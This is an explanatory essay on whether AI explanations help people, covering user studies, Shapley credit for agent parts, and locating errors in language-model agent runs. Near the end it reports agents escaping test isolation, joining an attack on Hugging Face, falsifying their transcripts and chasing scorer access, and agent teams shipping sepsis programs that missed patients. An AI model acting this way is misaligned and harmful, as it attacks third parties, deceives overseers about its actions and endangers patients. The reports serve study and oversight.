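A developer can first measure how well a language model does the task without writing out its reasoning. If it does just as well, the written reasoning may contain nothing the model needed. If it fails, the developer can plant a known influence or form of cheating and count how often a reader of the written reasoning finds it. That rate would apply only to the model and type of task tested, and the developer would have to measure it again after further training.

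## Whether explanations help the people who receive them

An explanation can describe a system's computation exactly and still be useless to the person who reads it. Researchers test whether explanations help by giving them to people and measuring the effects on understanding, trust and decisions. The best test of understanding is whether people can predict what the system will do, although many studies only ask them how well they think they understand it. Trust is warranted if people rely on the system when it is right and not when it is wrong. Decisions are the easiest of the three to measure, provided the researchers know the right answers.

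### Auditors and expert systems

Builders of expert systems had good reason to think users wanted explanations. Darlington cites a study in which doctors ranked explanation as the most important requirement for a medical advice system. But Ye and Johnson (1995) pointed out in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* that there was little evidence that explanations affected what users did with the advice.

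Ye and Johnson had 20 practising auditors evaluate the output of a simulated expert system for auditing. The system offered three types of explanation: traces like MYCIN's, justifications like XPLAIN's and strategies like NEOMYCIN's. If the system concluded that a company had overstated its income, a justification might be that a burst of sales in late December can mean the company recorded January's sales early. A strategy might be to check the largest accounts first.

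The explanations made the auditors more willing to accept the system's advice, and justifications changed their attitudes most. This fits Swartout's experience with doctors, who wanted the medical reasons behind a dose as well as the calculation. But Ye and Johnson measured acceptance, and conclusions in auditing can't readily be checked, so a good justification for a wrong conclusion might have persuaded the auditors just as well.

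### Car prices and SHAP scores

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, separately measured how people responded to right and wrong advice. In the study, 200 participants judged whether each of twelve used cars was worth more or less than $15,000, and could change their answers after seeing an AI model's recommendation. With the recommendation, 102 of them also saw SHAP scores for features of the car. The model was normally 98% accurate, so the researchers altered some of its inputs to make it wrong half the time. Participants never learned how well they were doing.

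On average, participants switched from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times and from a right answer to a wrong one 1.0 times, so the advice left each person with about 0.4 fewer correct answers out of twelve. Seeing the SHAP scores made no clear difference. Its correlation with following wrong advice was 0.105, which is too weak to distinguish from chance in a sample of 200. Its correlation with following right advice was 0.039.

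Matschak and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from a statistical model of the participants' attitudes. The SHAP scores made the system seem more transparent. People who found it more transparent also thought it more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with following more wrong advice. Overall, perceived transparency was associated almost equally with following wrong advice (0.173) and right advice (0.174), so people who felt they understood the system relied on it more without becoming more selective.

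Only the first step in this chain rests on random assignment. Participants rated the system after making all their decisions, so some may have called it competent because they had already followed it.

Other studies have produced conflicting results on over-reliance. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports research in which recommendations alone improved decisions, while adding a written explanation only made people more likely to comply, even when the advice was wrong. But *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes an experiment in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones.

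### The average effect on decisions

In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) combined 33 experiments in which people classified something with or without help. People who received AI advice with an explanation scored 0.52 standard deviations higher than people without any help. They scored only 0.09 standard deviations higher than people who received the advice alone (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16).

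An effect of 0.52 means that a randomly chosen person from the group with help would outscore a randomly chosen person from the other group about 64% of the time. An effect of 0.09 lowers that to about 53%, so nearly all the benefit comes from the advice rather than the explanations.

The average effect of 0.09 may be an overestimate, because the effect was 0.05 and not statistically significant in experiments with a low risk of bias, but 0.28 in those with a high risk. Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11, explanations by similar examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, but these differences could easily be due to chance. The results became fairly consistent once Haag removed five outlying comparisons, so the small average doesn't seem to come from large benefits in some experiments and harm in others. Haag counted only correct answers, so the analysis can't show whether explanations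 changed how people treated wrong advice.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment with similar results. Its 35 neurosurgeons were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also had a heat map. Of the changes they made to their decisions because of the heat map, 31% were for the worse. Doctors in other studies in the same review rated heat maps highly, so doctors' approval is a poor guide to whether the maps help.

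In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) suspect that the experiments gave people too little chance to learn. They re-analysed 74 studies from a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone. Only 10 had a condition in which participants found out the correct answer after each case.

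Berger and colleagues compare the person and the AI working together with whichever of them did better alone, which is a harder standard than Haag's. If a person scores 70%, the AI 85% and the two together 80%, the AI has helped the person, but the combination still fails because the AI did better alone. By this standard, combinations with explanations but no feedback scored −0.31. Combinations with both explanations and feedback scored 0.30, but the interval, from −0.18 to 0.48, includes zero.

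None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so the studies that provided it may have differed from the rest in other ways. Feedback could plausibly help, because people who see results can learn which explanations accompany mistakes. A nurse can find out whether there was a bed in the corridor, but a loan officer who refuses an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid.

### What people learn from explanations

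A wrong explanation can do harm even when the advice is right. In an experiment with 160 people, *Don't be Fooled* (2024) found that incorrect explanations attached to correct advice led people to reason about the task in flawed ways, and the harm lasted after the AI's help ended. Measuring only the decisions people made with the AI would have missed this effect.

Explanations can also teach people about their own limits. *Knowing (Not) to Know* describes two experiments in which experts could hand prediction tasks over to an AI system. Those who first received an explanation of the system's overall logic became better at judging their own ability to do a task, so they handed over more tasks and chose better which ones to hand over. That explanation was global and given in advance, whereas the SHAP scores in the car experiment explained one recommendation at a time.

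### A pancake robot and a rescue drone

Winikoff's method generates full and contrastive explanations from an agent's goals and beliefs, and he tested both kinds on people. Of 161 responses, he excluded 30 from people who failed attention checks and 27 with inconsistent answers about trust, leaving 104. One group of participants received full explanations, another received contrastive explanations and a third received none. Participants read about three actions by a robot making pancakes and three by a search-and-rescue drone.

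In one scenario, the robot has no mixer and stirs the ingredients by hand. The full explanation is that it wants to make pancake mix, wants to make pancakes and doesn't have a mixer. The contrastive explanation is only that it doesn't have a mixer.

The results include p-values, which give the probability of a difference at least this large if the type of explanation had no effect:

| | Contrastive compared with full | Compared with no explanation |
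|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot | Higher (p = 0.009) | No significant difference for either kind |
| Trust in the drone | Higher (p = 0.042) | No significant difference for either kind |
| Belief that the system did what it should | Higher in 2 of 6 scenarios | Full explanations lower in 2 of 6 |
| Self-rated understanding | Higher in 1 of 6 scenarios | Not measured |
| Quality and level of detail | No significant difference | Not measured |

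The paper reports the median trust ratings for full explanations inconsistently. One passage gives 3.0 for the robot and 3.17 for the drone, and another gives the reverse, so the statistical tests are more reliable than the medians. The result on understanding is weak, because with six separate tests there is about a 26% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 even if there were no real effects.

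Participants didn't always prefer the contrastive explanations, even though these led to more trust. When they saw both versions, they preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no clear preference in the rest. In one scenario where they preferred the full version, the drone had a low battery and flew towards a charging station. The contrastive explanation was that it was not yet at the station, which left out the battery. Winikoff suggests that a contrastive explanation may disappoint people if it rules out an alternative they never had in mind.

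A mistake in the materials may have affected the drone results. In two scenarios the drone had agreed to deliver supplies, but the full explanation said its task was guiding a first responder. The contrastive versions didn't mention this task. Participants may therefore have trusted the drone less because its full explanations contained an error rather than because they were long. The pancake explanations don't have this problem, and the difference in trust was clearer there.

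It is more surprising that explanations did no better than silence. Winikoff speculates that overly long or complex explanations reduce trust. Another possible reason is that many of the actions, such as taking ingredients out of a cupboard, needed no explanation. Explaining something obvious may make people wonder what they have missed. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale multiplied the odds that someone wanted an explanation by 3.3.

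### Why higher trust can be the wrong aim

The robot and drone acted sensibly in all six scenarios, so more trust was warranted. But because participants never saw the system make a mistake, the experiment couldn't show whether they had become better judges of it or less critical.

Suppose that without explanations, people accept 80% of a system's right recommendations and 40% of its wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 90% and 60%. They have become worse at telling right from wrong, since the gap between the two rates has shrunk from 40 points to 30. If rejecting a wrong recommendation leads to the right answer, the effect on decisions depends on the system's accuracy:

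| | System right 90% of the time | System right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| **Without explanations** | 78% correct decisions | 70% |
| **With explanations** | 85% | 65% |

The same explanation improves decisions with the better system and harms them with the worse one. Readers can't tell which change in behaviour produced the result from a study that reports only trust or only overall accuracy, so researchers need to report responses to right and wrong recommendations separately.

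This is one reason the existing results can't be used to rank the three traditions. Ye and Johnson studied professionals' beliefs about audit conclusions, Matschak and colleagues studied online participants' decisions about car prices, and Winikoff studied online participants' opinions of actions they had only read about. If justifications seem to work better than SHAP scores, the difference could come from the people, the task or the measure. Different testing habits make the comparison harder still. Abdul and colleagues, for example, noticed that user trials are scarce in machine learning.

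### A robot that opens medicine bottles

Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *A tale of two explanations*, came closer to a direct comparison by testing symbolic and sub-symbolic explanations of the same robot, which had learned from human demonstrations to open medicine bottles with safety caps. A symbolic planner supplied possible sequences of actions, such as push, twist and pull, while a neural network predicted the next action from the forces on the gripper.

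They divided 150 people into five groups. Everyone watched the robot succeed once and fail once. One group saw only the videos, while others also saw the planner's steps as they happened, a coloured display of the forces on the gripper, or both. The last group read a short summary after each video. Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted the robot to open a bottle. Finally, they watched a new attempt without explanations and predicted the robot's next action from eight options.

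The planner's steps raised trust compared with the videos alone (p = 0.027) and improved predictions (p = 0.004). Showing both displays also raised trust and improved predictions, but the force display alone did neither. The written summary improved predictions but did not raise trust.

The better predictions are more convincing than the higher trust ratings, because predictions can be checked against what the robot did. Everyone had seen the same success and the same failure, so the higher ratings show that the planner's display reassured people, not that the robot deserved more trust.

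The group that saw the planner and the group that saw the forces did not differ significantly, so the study doesn't show that symbolic explanations are better than sub-symbolic ones. The display showed how strong the forces were but, unlike a feature attribution, did not score how much each contributed to the robot's choice. No group received an explanation in terms of goals and beliefs, and nobody had to decide whether to let the robot continue.

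### An experiment that would compare all three

The hospital robot would suit a full comparison because it has a camera network, written route rules, and stored goals and beliefs. In each case, a nurse supervising from a screen would look at the situation and choose a corridor, then see the robot's choice and either allow it or overrule it. Recording the nurse's choice first would show whether a nurse who allowed the robot's choice was following the robot or had already chosen the same corridor.

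One group would see only the robot's choice. Three others would each also see one explanation, either the rule that fired, a heat map of the camera image, or the relevant goal and beliefs. A fifth group would see all three explanations. The researchers would have to check every explanation against the robot's records and keep the lengths similar, to avoid the problem with the drone.

The robot should be right in some cases and wrong in others, with faults in different parts of the system:

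- The camera network labels a patch of sunlight as an obstruction.
- A rule sends the robot on a detour although a porter is about to move the bed.
- The robot is still working towards a ten o'clock deadline that the laboratory has changed.

The main scores would be the share of right choices the nurses allowed and the share of wrong choices they overruled, with a separate score for each type of fault. If heat maps helped nurses catch the sunlight error and rule traces helped them catch the bad detour, the hospital would do better to choose explanations according to the faults it expected, or to provide more than one kind, than to pick the kind with the best overall score.

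The researchers could measure understanding by having the nurses predict the robot's route in new situations without explanations. They could measure trust by having the nurses estimate the chance that each choice was right and comparing these estimates with the results. Half of each group should also learn the outcome after every case, which would test the idea about feedback that Berger and colleagues could only examine indirectly.

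Such an experiment could easily be too small. An 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.09, the average that Haag found, would require about 1,900 people per group. With 100 per group, roughly the size of the car experiment, researchers can reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 or more. An explanation that exposes a particular fault should have a much larger effect on cases with that fault, so a hospital with a few hundred nurses would learn most by concentrating on those cases.

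## Explaining language-model agents: a test of all three views

Suppose the hospital also has a language-model agent that arranges its sample deliveries. When a ward emails a request, the agent reads it, looks up the laboratory's closing time, writes a short plan and books a robot. One afternoon the samples arrive after the laboratory has closed, and the ward manager wants to know why.

A language-model agent has features of all three kinds of system. Its language model is sub-symbolic, but the record of its plans, notes and tool calls looks much like one of MYCIN's traces. It also pursues a goal over many steps, as a BDI agent does.

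None of the standard explanations fits a language-model agent well. MYCIN displayed the rule it was applying, but a language model's written plan only becomes more input to the model, which can depart from it. A note such as "the laboratory closes at 17:00" resembles a BDI agent's belief, but no programmer has linked it to a condition that decides the next action. A heat map over an email can show which words influenced one choice, but a run may contain hundreds of choices.

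Researchers therefore try to explain the agent's trajectory, which they write as

τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T)

Here sₜ is the agent's state at step t, including its notes; aₜ is the action it takes; and oₜ is what it observes as a result, such as a tool's output.

### Dividing credit among parts that need one another

*Interpreting Agentic Systems* argues that Shapley values can't meaningfully divide credit among the parts of an agent. Shapley's rule needs a result for every combination of parts, but if a planner can't work without the output of a reader component, most combinations are undefined or certain to fail. The paper adds that such parts multiply one another's effects, so their contributions don't separate into independent amounts.

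The paper gives no worked example, but the delivery agent can be used as one. Suppose it has a reader that understands 90% of requests correctly, a planner that makes a good plan 50% of the time, and a booker that makes the right booking 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the agent succeeds on 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 36% of requests, and on none if any part is missing.

Under Shapley's rule, whichever part comes last in an order gets the whole 0.36, because the others achieve nothing without it. Each part comes last in a third of the orders, so each gets 0.12. The planner is the weakest part, but the scores would be the same if the reader were the weakest, so the paper is right that they are useless for finding the fault.

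Its reasons are less convincing. The combinations are defined here, since an agent without a planner has a success rate of zero. Shapley's rule also allows contributions to depend on each other, as the joint effect of income and debt on the loan score showed.

The real trouble is that removing a part is the wrong comparison. An engineer wants to know how much would improve if a part worked properly. To find out, the engineer can replace a part's output with the correct one, perhaps supplied by a person, and apply the same rule to the gains:

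| Part | Success rate if only this part is corrected | Shapley credit for the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | 40% | 0.07 |
| Planner | 72% | 0.43 |
| Booker | 45% | 0.14 |

The credits add up to 0.64, the difference between the present 36% and a perfect score. The planner's credit is the average gain from correcting it, taken over all the orders in which the parts can be corrected. The gain is 0.36 if the planner is corrected first, 0.40 if it comes after only the reader, 0.45 after only the booker and 0.50 if it comes last. The credits identify the weakest part, so the paper's objection applies to one use of Shapley values, not to the rule itself.

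To correct a plan, somebody has to know what a good one would have been. The number of combinations of corrected and uncorrected parts also grows quickly. Three parts have only eight, but treating each step of a 40-step run as a part would give about a trillion. The scores also describe the agent's average performance, so they can't explain why these particular samples were late.

*Interpreting Agentic Systems* makes a stronger argument about errors that carry over from one step to later ones. Suppose the agent looks up the laboratory's closing time at step 2, gets "15:00", and writes "17:00" in its notes. At step 4 it plans around the wrong time, and at step 7 it books a robot for 16:15. A heat map for step 7 might highlight "17:00" in the notes. It would be faithful to the model's choice at that step, but the mistake happened at step 2.

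The paper also points out that explanations of different parts are hard to combine. A heat map scores pixels or words, while a log lists actions, and there is no common scale for comparing how much each mattered to the failure. In a busy system, the records of many users' requests may also overlap. The paper recommends building test cases with planted faults and judging explanations by whether they help people predict, prevent and diagnose failures.

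### Checking whole runs against six criteria

Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, compared feature attribution with checks on an agent's whole run. They first tested attribution on a task that suits it, sorting job advertisements into IT and non-IT. They altered the advertisements slightly and measured how stable the ranking of important words was, with 1 meaning that the order did not change. The score was 0.86 for a simple formula that adds up word weights and 0.61 for a small neural network.

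These scores measure stability, not faithfulness. A method could still score 1 if its explanations did not depend on the model, much as some saliency maps barely changed when researchers randomised a network's upper layers.

Chaduvula and colleagues then examined agents on two sets of tasks. In TAU-bench Airline, an agent based on the model o4-mini handled 50 customer-service requests, such as changing a booking. In AssistantBench, an agent based on GPT-4.1 tried to answer 33 questions by searching the web. Another model, GPT-5, read the record of each run and judged whether the agent had violated any of six criteria:

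- Intent alignment: its actions fit the goal.
- Plan adherence: it kept to a coherent plan.
- Tool correctness: it called tools in a valid way.
- Tool choice: it picked suitable tools.
- State consistency: it kept track of the situation.
- Error recovery: it noticed mistakes and recovered from them.

On the airline tasks, losing track of the situation was the clearest sign of failure. The judge found this problem in 52.6% of failed runs and 19.4% of successful ones. Agents succeeded in 73.5% of the runs without it and 37.5% of the runs with it. A customer-service agent that forgets which flight it has cancelled makes the same kind of mistake as the delivery agent with the wrong closing time.

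Other criteria were less informative. The judge found poor error recovery in about 68% of both failed and successful runs. Invalid tool calls were more common in successful runs (45.2%) than in failed ones (31.6%). Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that most of these errors were minor, and that the agents making them may have been attempting more complex operations.

To connect the two kinds of explanation, the researchers turned each airline run into six yes-or-no facts, one per criterion. They fitted a simple formula that predicted success from these facts, then used SHAP to explain its predictions. Intent alignment had the largest average influence (0.473), followed by state consistency (0.422) and tool correctness (0.415). The other three criteria had averages between 0.09 and 0.12.

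Chaduvula and colleagues conclude that SHAP can summarise what matters across many runs but can't show where a particular run went wrong. The conclusion is reasonable, but the experiment was almost certain to support it, because they gave SHAP six facts about each run and no information about individual steps. They didn't test whether attribution could explain the language model's own choices, for example by identifying which words in the notes led it to call a tool. They also didn't measure how often the judge located the right step.

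### How far those numbers can be trusted

The fall from 73.5% to 37.5% is based on few runs, since the percentages correspond to 25 successes in 34 runs and 6 in 16. If losing track made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If none of the six criteria made a difference and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one such result would be about 15%.

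The published figures are also inconsistent. The rates for the airline tasks imply 31 successes and 19 failures, but another table reports 28 and 22. If the second table is right, three runs counted as successes were failures. If the agent kept track in all three, its success rate in runs where it kept track falls to 65%, which narrows the gap from 36 points to 27. If it lost track in all three, the gap grows to 55 points. The direction of the result is the same in both cases, but its size is uncertain.

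For AssistantBench, the paper reports an accuracy of 17.39% but only 2 successes in 33 tasks, or 6%. The benchmark gives partial credit for some answers, which may explain the difference, but the paper doesn't discuss it. Two successes are too few to show much about how they differ from failures. Poor tool choice appeared in 15 of the 31 failures and in neither success, but this would happen by chance about 29% of the time.

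Another uncertainty is that the judge, GPT-5, might be more inclined to find that the agent lost track when the record suggests that a run failed. GPT-5 was not told the outcome, but the record often contains clues, such as a customer's booking that the agent has visibly ruined. Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are partly subjective and that their results show correlation, not causation. They could have tested for causation by correcting the agent's notes at the moment it lost track and letting it continue.

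Their most practical proposal is the Minimal Explanation Packet, which combines an explanation with the evidence behind it, such as tool outputs and saved states, and with a check on its reliability, such as replaying the run. A ward manager who received one could compare the "17:00" in the agent's notes with the "15:00" that the timetable tool returned.

### Finding the agent and the step

Other researchers have tried to locate the exact mistake that caused a failure. This is harder when several language-model agents share a task, because one agent may act sensibly on another's bad information. In 2025 Shaokun Zhang, Ming Yin and colleagues collected records of failed runs from 127 such systems and had people label the agent and step responsible for each failure. They defined the decisive error as the earliest step at which a correction would have turned the failure into a success.

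In the delivery example, the decisive error is the wrong note at step 2, because it is the earliest error whose correction would have saved the samples. Correcting the plan at step 4 or the booking at step 7 would also have saved them. Choosing the earliest error suits an engineer who wants to remove the source of the problem, but someone designing a safety check might prefer the latest point at which the agent could still have recovered.

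Zhang and colleagues asked language models to find the decisive error by reading the whole record at once, by reading it step by step, or by repeatedly splitting it in half and choosing which half contained the error. The best method for identifying the agent responsible was right 53.5% of the time. The best accuracy for identifying the step where the error occurred was only 14.2%, and some methods did worse than guessing.

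Later methods had the model reason about what a correction would change. Alva West and colleagues, also in 2025, had it infer the hidden cause of an action, propose a minimal correction, and predict how the rest of the run would have gone. The method found the step responsible in 47.5% of failures in automatically generated systems, compared with 16.7% for the earlier approach. In the hand-designed systems, which were more complex, it found the step in 29.3% of failures, compared with 12.1%.

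The improvement is large, but an engineer using the better result would still check the wrong step more often than the right one. The model also predicts the effect of a correction instead of testing it. Guibin Zhang and colleagues produced firmer evidence the same year by replaying failed runs with corrected steps and planting faults in successful ones. They used the results to train a small model to locate errors, and its feedback improved the performance of existing multi-agent systems by 4.8% to 14.2%.

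Language models can respond differently to the same input, so one successful replay of a run might be luck. An engineer has to repeat the run several times with and without the correction and compare the success rates.

### What the agents were trying to do

An investigation in the summer of 2026 shows how goals and beliefs can be used to explain what language-model agents do. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test found a way to exchange messages, although they were supposed to be isolated. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three researchers from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying why the agents had done this.

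METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) relies mainly on about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged. The investigators concluded that most of the agents were more interested in how the test was scored than in stealing the answers, which was the obvious explanation for their behavior.

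This makes sense only in light of the agents' false belief about how they would be scored. Each agent had to retrieve a secret string from a program by exploiting a particular flaw. Many of the tasks were impossible as set, but the agents had found another way to get the string and could have submitted it for full marks. However, they had read the paper that introduced the test and believed that a scorer would check their transcripts and reject any string obtained in the wrong way, although OpenAI had set up no such check.

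The agents' false belief about the scoring explains why they kept working on a problem they had already solved and tried to alter the records of their own actions. An observer who knew only how the scoring really worked would find this behaviour baffling.

The investigators had AI agents label the motives in the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time. An agent could have several motives:

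| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Nearly every agent had both of the most common motives, so the table can't show which was stronger. When each agent was assigned one main motive, about 60% were classified as trying to understand or access the scorer, and about 30% as trying to find solutions or other agents' records. METR warns that these two motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might look for another's records in order to learn about the scorer.

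The agents' actions provide a partial check on what they wrote. Some ran experiments that could produce useful information for the group but would probably ruin their own chances. Concern for their own scores doesn't explain this well, and their reasoning often referred to helping "peers" or the "collective". The investigators also searched all the transcripts for signs that agents had considered alerting a human. They found between three and six cases, and none of those agents went through with it.

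### Limits of an explanation by motive

The investigators had no time to check the motive labels in detail. They had to delegate much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR found no instance of the model lying in its analysis, but couldn't rule it out.

The records were not entirely reliable either, because agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, making it look as though a command had produced a different result. The cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests. Still, they undermine an advantage that symbolic traces normally have, which is that the system cannot rewrite them, as MYCIN could not rewrite its history tree. An agent with enough access to its own computer may be able to change the log that is meant to explain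 its actions.

Written reasoning can also omit what influenced a model, so the best test would have been an experiment in which investigators told new copies of the agents that nobody would check their transcripts. If the agents had then simply submitted the string, the explanation by false belief would have been much stronger. The investigators couldn't run this experiment because OpenAI had deactivated the main model and restricted access to it.

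The investigation also did not cover how training had produced these tendencies. The Decoder reports that METR had earlier called for investigations into both the "motives" behind such incidents and the training and deployment conditions that led to them. In Malle and colleagues' terms, the belief about the scorer is the agents' reason, and the training that made them so persistent is causal history. Researchers can find the belief by reading transcripts, but to learn where the persistence came from, they need to study the training data or train other models for comparison.

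### When the fault lies with the group

Some failures can't be attributed to a single agent. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found across 12 tasks that teams of agents could be more effective than a single agent but behave less ethically. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the reason in *Aligning AI Teams*.

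In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. At $4,000 for each treated patient and $500 for each of the others, the average comes to at least $1,445 per patient.

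Srinivasan and colleagues tested five Claude models, each as a single agent and as a team of a manager and eight programmers. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

Their explanation is diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. The idea comes from a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, in which students heard what sounded like someone having a seizure at the other end of an intercom. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. In the sepsis task, programmers each responsible for one module were less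 likely to test the whole program, notice that it was missing patients, or fix it when they did notice.

To see how much this accounted for, they used a language model to label whether anyone in each run had tested the whole program, discovered harm and attempted a fix. They then checked how far the single agent's advantage shrank when they compared runs with the same labels:

| Compared runs matched on | Single agent's advantage in share of cases caught |
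|---|---|
| Model only | 24.1 points |
| Testing as well | 18.4 points |
| Testing and discovery | 16.8 points |
| Testing, discovery and attempted fix | 3.9 points |

The three behaviours together account for 84% of the advantage. Most of that comes from the last one, which is the closest to the result itself. A team that tries to fix a program that misses patients will usually end up with one that misses fewer. The labelling model had to quote the transcript as evidence for every label, but it also knew each run's final score. Chaduvula's team was more careful about this.

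Changing who was responsible for safety provides better evidence. Results usually improved when the manager had to appoint one programmer to ensure the safety of the whole system, with authority to change anyone's code. Only combining this with a written safety specification reliably brought teams up to the single agent's level. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety did not, which suggests that a general reminder isn't enough.

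The explanation fits less well on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview's team was only 3 points worse than the single agent, and the other models' teams were 12 to 17 points worse. The three behaviours consistently explained part of this gap for only one model. All five models were from Anthropic, so other companies' agents may behave differently.

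Searching for the responsible agent and step could easily mislead an engineer here. Any of the eight programmers could have tested the whole program, so correcting any one of them might have prevented the failure. The earliest correctable step might be the manager's division of the work, which gave nobody the job of checking the result. In that case, the fault is in how the team was organised, and retraining one programmer would not fix it.

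### What each tradition can contribute

The three traditions are useful for different parts of the inquiry. The symbolic tradition offers exact records and rules that software can check. A simple rule could compare the closing time in the delivery agent's notes with the one the timetable tool returned, and stop the agent at step 2 if the two differed. The rule needs no access to the language model, but somebody has to anticipate the mistake, and the log has to be stored where the agent can't alter it.

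Researchers can use sub-symbolic methods to test what an agent's text leaves uncertain. If an agent writes that a scorer will read its transcript, researchers with access to the model can look for that belief in its activations, change those activations, and see whether the agent behaves differently. Chalmers's proposal to log a system's beliefs and goals would make these tests routine, but nobody can yet produce such logs reliably for open-ended tasks. Studying activations could also explain why the delivery agent wrote "17:00" when the tool had returned "15:00", a slip the agent probably had no reason for.

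The agent-based tradition supplies the hypothesis to test, here that the agents wanted a passing score and believed someone would check their transcripts. Without that hypothesis, the investigators would have had thousands of recorded actions with no apparent purpose. The tradition also suggests useful questions about an ordinary failure, such as whether the agent had the wrong goal, a false belief, or a sensible plan that another agent spoiled.

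### Old problems with new names

Most of this research makes little use of the older work on agents. None of the 49 references in Chaduvula and colleagues' paper is about BDI agents or explainable agency. Yet their advice to link each action to the agent's goals, observations and changes of plan closely resembles what Langley and colleagues asked of autonomous agents in 2017. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* refers to agents' "internal beliefs and strategies" but doesn't discuss the earlier work on building agents from such components.

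Some of the neglect is understandable. Like an agent trained by trial and error, a language-model agent has no goal-plan tree for Winikoff's method to search, and a goal it writes in its notes may have no effect on what it does. Researchers can't simply apply the old methods, but they could ask the questions those methods answer.

Srinivasan and colleagues cite two textbooks on multi-agent systems, one of them by Michael Wooldridge, but they take their main idea from social psychology. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque had proposed a relevant theory in the agent literature in 1991. They argued that members of a team are committed to more than their own tasks, and that a member who discovers that the shared goal is impossible should make sure the others know. The theory fits the sepsis task well, since the task's two goals could not both be met.

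The new experiments also show where that theory may fall short. One version of the sepsis team required any programmer who found a safety concern to report it to the manager, much as Cohen and Levesque would have wanted. This rule didn't reliably close the gap, since a duty to report a problem does little good if nobody is assigned to look for it.
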